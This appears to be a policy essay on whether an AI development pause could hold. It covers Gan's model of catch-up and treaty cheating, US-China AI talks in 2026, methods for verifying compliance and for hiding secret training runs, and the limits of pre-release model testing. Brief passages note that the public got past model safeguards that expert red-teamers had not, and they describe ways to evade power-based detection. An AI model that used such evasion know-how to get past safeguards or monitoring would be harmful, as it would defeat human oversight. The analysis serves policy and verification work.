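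**Open weights.** Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and developers around the world build on them because they are cheap and good. This spreads Chinese software and cloud services, but it doesn't give China a knowledge advantage, because American companies can study the models too. The Fudan researchers think Washington increasingly worries that China will be first to use AI throughout its economy, even if American companies keep building the strongest models.

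A pause at the frontier would do little to stop that kind of competition, because factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing models. It also seems odd for Washington to license the sale of 750,000 chips to its main rival, or for Beijing to order so few, if either believes that a few months' lead will decide everything. Both choices have other explanations, since Washington wants Nvidia to keep its Chinese customers and Beijing wants its own chip industry. Still, they suggest that the two governments may value the lead less than their speeches imply.

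### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer

Gan shows why, if China is six months behind, it could take longer than six months to catch up during a US pause. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and advancing at the same speed, but four-fifths of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower slows as it catches up, because there is less left to learn. It moves at about 60% of its original speed when it has closed half the gap, and at 20% as it draws level, when all its progress comes from its own research. Catching up takes about 12 months, instead of the six it would take at the original speed.

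In Gan's simplest version, a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap when the leader stops, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. With u = δG ÷ a, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months. Dividing that time by the original lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u. The ratio is 1 if the follower does all its own research and rises as it depends more on copying. In the example, u is about 3.9, so catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead.

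The 12-month figure is an assumption, though, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calculated that it would require 81% diffusion in his full model, where research also speeds up as models improve. If Chinese companies depend less on copying than that, they would catch up sooner, and with no copying they would need only six months.

Gan also estimates the effect of a pause in a scenario where a single country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, would cut it to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length.

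These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI, perhaps because it can protect the world from the other's models. If the follower's work stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. So a country gains little from pausing alone if it trusts its own safety research but can't influence its rival's.

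A leader can also slow down without stopping. Gan calculates that it would keep its lead indefinitely by using only 0.86% of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed, but it would have almost no time to react to surprises. The timing of the slowdown matters even more. In one simulation, the leader slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, which happens mostly when its models are already very powerful. The follower then catches up at the most dangerous stage, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. Amodei's proposed speed limits could carry the same risk if they bind only companies in democratic countries.

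### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

A joint pause can last longer, but each country has to worry that the other will secretly resume. In Gan's main example, the two countries agree to pause for 36 months and pay for monitoring. Honest cooperation gives a country a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors don't catch it in time, but only 1.0 if they do, because the other country restarts and the two race.

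Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time is about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by no more than that. Racing remains a stable outcome, because neither country wants to pause if the other won't. Good monitoring thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.

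A pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A cheater who starts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose models are frozen. One who starts a year later has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and one who starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so the countries must pay for closer monitoring even though the visible gap between their models hasn't changed. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

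That number depends on a long list of assumptions. The table shows how it moves when one of them changes.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period Gan could analyse |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating comes to light | 10.9 |
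| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does more of its own research (41% of its progress from diffusion instead of 81%) | 2.5 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

The assumption about the follower's own research is the most doubtful. In the main example, that research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for a country with dozens of serious AI companies and its own chip industry. Raising the figure to about 18% gives the 2.5-month result, so an agreement with China might need much cheaper monitoring to be worth signing.

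Another assumption makes Gan's result too pessimistic. He counts a follower that cheats as having won once it passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, because it has more compute. So cheating would decide the outcome only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance in a war.

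The game also uses milder risks than the rest of the paper. If a race carries the main scenario's 80% risk, the leader would rather let a cheater win than start a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes more believable as safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, but with the main scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

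Deterrence doesn't guarantee safety either. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, and at Gan's price neither country would pay for it.

The number is less robust than the general lesson that a long pause needs either monitoring that gets faster over time or a limit on new chips. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but if that growth stopped, the time to respond would stop shrinking. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would track chips from the factory, therefore addresses a problem that would keep getting worse under a limit on training runs alone. The same applies to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

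### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Negotiations between the United States and China have been much less ambitious than the proposals. Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but produced no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a second round of the AI talks never took place.

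Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that they had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. Bessent said its purpose was a protocol on best practices, to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Such an agreement would restrain criminals and terrorists without requiring either government to restrain itself.

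According to China Central Television's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), the US and China began their dialogue on AI in September during trade talks in New York, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the channel for AI incidents and another round of talks. According to the statements printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington promised the next exchange of the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" by November, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised it in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's new name for the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set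 up AI safety channel* (2026). In *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term, and it kept using its own.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on November 10 that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session.

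The leaders discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other uses of force. It limits how armies use AI, but not how fast companies develop it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) likewise describes the dialogue as including no commitment to slow down.

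Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks both sides may prefer to build trust by starting with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade. Governments in an assurance game need more trust, and a working incident channel could supply some, because each country would see whether the other reports its accidents honestly.

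### What each government wants

Bessent thinks Washington can discuss safety with Beijing because the United States is ahead, and he wants it to stay ahead. He told Reuters in May that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI and spread them to the world. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

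On September 28 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations, and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, Xinhua reported. A foreign journalist had suggested to him that the new US-China AI dialogue reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones. The journalist said that before founding its own international AI organisation, China had wanted ethical rules and human control, whereas the Americans wanted little more than warnings about accidents. Guo answered that talking to Washington was part of building a stable relationship based on respect and equality, according to The Paper's *中美人工智能对话机制更多体现美方思路？* (2026).

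That answer fits China's approach to the 2024 talks in Geneva. Its delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, while other ministries with technical expertise played supporting roles. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks. China also used the meeting to complain about American restrictions on chips.

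The Fudan researchers Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi consider chips the most practical test of whether both sides are sincere. They expect China to refuse "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, and to avoid building important infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off. They think the conditions for comprehensive cooperation on AI are poor for now, but see a shared interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful in September. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

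None of these Chinese statements includes an offer to slow down if the United States does. They do make it harder to claim that China would refuse any limit, and Xi is more willing than Trump to endorse international rules in public. But both governments mostly talk about misuse by other people. If officials believe the danger comes from terrorists who get hold of a model, they will want better security and see little reason to stop building. The payoffs come closer to those of the assurance game only if leaders think their own companies could lose control of their models. Xi's remark about human control hints at that worry but is too vague to show how seriously he takes it.

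American negotiators could learn more by proposing a small, reversible restraint that both sides can observe, such as advance notice of large training runs. They would learn something even if China refused, and they would give up little if it accepted.

### Countries and companies outside an agreement

Even if the United States and China both paused, others might continue. A company could move its researchers abroad, or a rich government could try to take the lead. The United Arab Emirates, for example, announced plans with the United States in May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

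Such a country would start with far less compute than the leaders. Gan's formula for a rival that does all its own research also applies here. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about a third as fast. The table shows how many months it would need to reach a frozen frontier.

| Newcomer's starting point | Its compute doubles every six months | It gets no new chips |
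|---|---|---|
| Two years behind | 21 | 41 |
| Six months behind, by starting from an open-weight model | 11 | 16 |

These are illustrations, not predictions. Having a model's weights doesn't give the newcomer the skill to build a better one, so it would probably take longer than the second row suggests. But in this example a good open-weight model saves the newcomer more time than a continuing supply of chips does, so a pause would last longer if developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models some time before it began.

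New chips are easier to withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If the United States and China both wanted to keep newcomers out, they could put great pressure on these suppliers and their customers. A US House committee has advanced a bill, the MATCH Act, that would align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill is meant to hold back China, but the same controls could support an agreement that included China.

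The US government's November rules on overseas data centres also show that governments can try to regulate who rents computing power as well as who buys it. A company that moved abroad to escape a pause would need tens of thousands of chips in one place or a cloud provider willing to risk its American licences. It could still make progress with better algorithms, which need far less hardware and are harder to detect.

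Other countries would probably resent a pause that kept the United States and China ahead and denied everyone else chips. The two countries could offer access to their existing models in exchange for joining, and they would give up much less than if they shared new ones. For a government that mainly wants useful AI for its schools and hospitals, that might be better than spending years and billions of dollars trying to catch up.

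## Could anyone check that a pause was being kept?

In Gan's main example, a country no longer benefits from cheating once it has about a one-in-three chance of getting caught in time. To catch cheating that often, inspectors would have to find out where a country's AI chips are, what those chips are running and what its researchers are working on, even if its government tried to deceive them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem by how a country could cheat. It could lie about what its known data centres are doing, or describe the work honestly and hope nobody notices that the work breaks the rules. It could also run unreported work on known chips, or keep secret chips. A country that cheats will choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if hidden ones are easy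 to run.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing the chips for only about 15% of the total. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources, and governments with access to sales records could do much better.

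New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the fast memory they need, and one firm, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if that failed. The stock of untracked chips would then stop growing and shrink as they wore out. Because that stock keeps growing until tracking starts, there is a good reason to start a register early, even for someone who doesn't want a pause yet.

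A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key and puts it in a computer there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting that key the main security problem.

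The US Congress may soon require location checks, but to stop smuggling rather than to support a treaty. The Chip Security Act would let companies choose among inspections, attestations and timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but they are not yet law.

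The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Alphabet reportedly already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The technique seems to work, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

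Trust would be a bigger obstacle for a treaty. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips have any back doors. China would be very unlikely to accept a tracking system run by an American company under American law, so it and the United States would need software that both had examined, or inspectors to count the chips.

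### Six ways to see what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect all four kinds of cheating. They designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, far above the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

The first layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data behind every result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its parameters. This layer gives inspectors the most direct view, but they have to trust chips that the other side owns and may have designed. Intel reported 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, and Britain's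 AI Security Institute has tested this kind of technology with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would stop a capable government. Fixing flaws in the hardware could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s.

Network taps, the second layer, copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sides could examine the devices beforehand and add some versions to existing data centres. But a tap misses whatever happens inside a single chip, and it can't read encrypted traffic without the key. Manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to tap every connection. A tamper-proof processor that sits beside the AI chip and records what the chip does could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than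 two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The third layer combines physical sensors, such as power meters, with spot checks. Inspectors would repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. If a company had faked 5% of its records, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. Inspectors would then use the meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. Even a 2% error here could hide the work of 20,000 chips at a company with a million.

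Power use can also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

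They then tested eight ways to hide training. Varying the amount of work in each step enormously worked best, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, this method also required about two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

These are good results for a cheap meter, but all the power data came from a simulation. The method is also designed to detect training in which the chips work in step. Reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, looks more like ordinary use, and so does a model doing AI research.

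The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way to report violations, and perhaps a reward. GPT-4's developers named 287 contributors, and Gemini's named 1,254. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would also pick loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

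Interviews, the fifth layer, can catch people who never meant to reveal anything if their stories don't match, but good liars may avoid detection. The sixth layer is national intelligence, which countries can gather without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries without strong spy services would have to rely on those that have them.

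Governments could start using all three human layers on short notice, while the technical layers still need years of work. But the human layers are likely to become less reliable, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and a secret project that needs fewer people has fewer who might reveal it. The six layers are also less independent than they look, because keeping a project's staff small and loyal weakens all three human layers at once.

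### How long would a secret training run take?

Suppose a country hides some H100 chips and uses them to train a model. The time it needs is the size of the run divided by the chips' combined output:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second per chip and assumes that the chips achieve 40% of it, which gives about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day. The table uses these figures and the paper's estimate of about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

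| Hidden H100s | Power | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 32 MW | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 200,000 | 320 MW | Less than a day | 7 days | 10 weeks |

The number of chips in the last row is about 1% of the world's stock. A register that listed 99% of all chips could therefore still leave out enough to complete the largest training run in ten weeks, if the missing chips were as fast as H100s.

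Anyone cheating would still have to house the chips somewhere. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Parshall counts only around fifty American industrial sites that use enough power to conceal another 32 megawatts, and they are well-documented places such as refineries and steel mills.

A cheat might instead spread the chips across many small sites. In ordinary training the chips need to be close together because they exchange results constantly, but with newer methods each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally sends its changes to the others. Parshall asks how many random inspections would be needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one small site within two years. He assumes that each site has 16 chips and shares the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the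 site does. The United States has about 235,000 such businesses.

| Size of the run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | About 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

The first row follows from Parshall's method but is not his own. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Inspectors would be good at detecting the largest training runs, which need many accomplices, but bad at detecting a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

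Parshall's figures are based on the assumptions that a visiting inspector always finds the chips and that the electricity data is accurate. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company on its own territory, but much less so when the government itself is cheating, since it could falsify the data or build a power plant that isn't connected to the grid.

Utilities have already found hidden users of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as 16 chips. The utility BC Hydro compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded and cut the theft by more than 80%.

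Whether the risk of detection deters a cheat depends on what the cheat hopes to gain. In Parshall's account, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance is enough to deter cheating. If a government thought a secret model was worth 19 times the penalty, it would take a 95% chance.

### Why counting chips is not enough

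The calculations so far assume that training methods stay the same. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 20,000 chips today will need fewer than 10,000 about eight months from now, and could then be too small for satellites to find reliably.

The table shows how many H100s would be needed to do the work that 20,000 do today in the same time. The second column shows the number if the current trend continues. The third uses Parshall's assumption that methods would improve by 50% a year under a treaty. The last shows the number if research falls to a tenth of its present level and progress slows in proportion, which is a crude simplification.

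| Years from now | Methods improve threefold a year | 50% a year | Research falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,700 | 13,300 | 17,900 |
| 3 | 740 | 5,900 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 82 | 2,600 | 11,500 |

Eighty-two chips fit in about ten servers, and no known method would reliably find every cluster that small in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable. Inspectors could still track new chips and watch declared data centres.

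Baker and colleagues think verification could monitor the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences, but they don't expect it to keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think rules on chip production could make verification useful for longer. The table suggests that limits on research could also add years, if they were enforceable.

### Could inspectors monitor research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, starts with the discouraging fact that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or about 10²¹ operations in total. On the assumptions above, eight chips could do that many in about two days.

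But small experiments often mislead, and researchers usually need larger ones to tell whether an idea works at scale. The people who can advance the frontier are also rare, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. That estimate is speculative, and it would matter less once AI systems could do the research.

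Scher favours automated checks for organisations that admit to working near the forbidden area. An AI system would read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. Inspectors could also be stationed on site full time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have been at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans beforehand and submit their results before publishing them.

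Inspectors could also review the methods used in every training run on monitored chips. A team might invent a new method on a small secret cluster, but would then want to use it in a large data centre, where inspectors could recognise it. This wouldn't help if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

He would rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI whistleblowers might also need asylum for themselves and their families. Other methods on the list include search warrants from an international judge, sting operations and lie detectors.

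Some of these measures would seriously restrict scientific freedom. A government that can read researchers' files, monitor their computers and approve their papers can also use those powers against its critics. Scher warns of political repression and harm to legitimate research, and leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. A vaguer boundary would lead researchers to avoid more lawful work to be safe.

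Mistakes would be common too, because nearly everyone under surveillance would be innocent. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a lie detector catches 80% of the guilty but wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 24 guilty people and 2,997 innocent ones. Inspectors could use such a test to decide whom to investigate next, but not as grounds for punishing anyone.

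Monitoring electricity has a similar problem. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts. Parshall doesn't address legal and privacy questions, but his method could at least avoid monitoring most homes. Sixteen AI chips use about 20 times as much power as a typical household, so he thinks a cheat is very unlikely to hide them in a home, and he concentrates on business meters. Whistleblower channels are much less invasive than either method, and Scher considers them among the most effective, so they seem the best place to start.

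### What made uranium countable?

Chips share two of the features that make it possible to inspect nuclear material. They are physical objects that a cheater can't copy, and few factories can make them. They are even easier to count than nuclear material, which moves through some plants as a gas or a liquid, so operators always lose track of a little of it. In other ways, chips are much less suited to inspection.

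| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | Stable, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form | Falls as training methods improve |
| Signs of its presence | Radiation, and particles that stay on surfaces | Heat and electricity use, which many other machines share |
| Switching to a forbidden use | Needs further enrichment or chemical processing | Needs different software |
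| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| Copying the result | Every bomb needs more material | A trained model costs almost nothing to copy |

The most important difference between chips and reactor fuel is probably how quickly a chip can switch to a forbidden use. A country that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb usually has to move or process it first, which inspectors can notice. A data centre can do work for hospitals one day and train a forbidden model the next without anyone moving a chip, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

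Copying also makes late detection less useful. Governments can remove a stock of enriched uranium once inspectors discover it, but if inspectors discover a secret training run after it ends, copies of the model may already be in several other places. The short life of chips helps inspectors, because a hidden stock of chips loses value unless the cheat can get replacements.

### What could inspectors use now?

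Scher and Thiergart think countries could start immediately by sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Most of their other methods need years of development, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. However, companies and governments would have to let a rival's inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

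A complete shutdown would be the easiest pause to verify, because an idle data centre uses little power and inspectors could cut the supply from a single point. It would also switch off the models people already use. A pause on training alone would keep those models running, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from other work, which is the task verification technology handles worst.

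One fairly simple solution is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links out of it. To train one large model together, the groups would have to exchange huge amounts of data. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters might be 2 terabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send at 10 megabits a second. The same link could still send users more than a megabyte of text a second.

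Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would weaken the limit. The limit also wouldn't stop anyone from using the chips to write code or generate training data for a secret project elsewhere, since text passes easily through a slow link.

By late 2026, engineers had built prototypes for checking a chip's location, and Nvidia had developed monitoring software that could support such checks, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Three other methods are still mainly proposals: computing centres that rival governments both trust, network taps across a whole frontier data centre, and reliable automated checks on research. Rival governments do not appear to have tested any of these methods on each other's data centres.

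Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-proof monitoring devices, about the price of 137 H100 chips. They want pilot projects first, then leading security experts to try to defeat the designs, and only then mass production. The United States and China could begin with one small data centre each, where a team from the host country tries to hide a training run from the other country's inspectors.

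## Can tests before release find the dangers that matter?

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has that ability, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it.

### What a test can establish

Tests have produced their clearest positive results in cybersecurity. Mythos found and exploited flaws that programmers had missed for nearly two decades, and the software's maintainers could check each flaw themselves.

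Tests that find no danger are harder to interpret. METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini shortly before their release in April 2025, and complained that it had little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR thought the models could score higher with more "elicitation effort". Elicitation means finding the instructions, tools and settings with which a model performs best. A criminal who spends six months on this may get much better performance from a model than a tester who had a few weeks.

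Large numbers of users make the problem worse. Suppose testers ask a model for help with an attack 1,000 times and it refuses every time. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests (3 divided by the number of attempts). If users made a million such requests a day, the model could still comply with up to about 3,000 of them. Attackers will also try things the testers didn't. In the case Finke describes, this is how members of the public got past safeguards that had withstood 3,000 hours of expert attempts.

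Drug trials are worth running even though they can't prove that a medicine will never harm anyone, and the same is true of tests on AI models. But a regulator that blocks a model only when a test finds a danger will approve some dangerous models, because the testers ran out of time or didn't think to look for the danger.

### A biology test with real people

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so testers measure things that might predict it. Most use written questions, and the best models already outperform experts on some of these. But growing cells or producing a virus also takes practical skill, which written questions don't measure.

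Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without written procedures, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study mainly measured how many people completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of this process.

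Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The models helped more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

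The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect even a fairly large effect. The result is consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

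The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes, or about the models of late 2026. A government that used it to approve a new model today would be relying on a test of models more than a year old.

### Thirty days, and tests that wear out

The laboratory work alone took nearly twice as long as the 30-day review that Hassabis proposes, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the work ended. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports, it roughly quadrupled between the start of the trial and the publication of its results.

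Other thorough investigations take longer than a month. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn studying only how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Thirty days is enough for automated tests that already exist, such as a set of hacking tasks. For slower tests, testers could start on an earlier version of the model and use the final month to check whether anything important has changed. This is practical, since OpenAI has given outside testers early versions since GPT-4. But if a developer adds an ability late in training, the testers may not notice that their earlier results no longer apply.

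Tests also become less useful over time. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, evaluators can't tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. Test questions leak into training data, and developers may tune their models to do well on familiar tests. METR has published research under a headline saying that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

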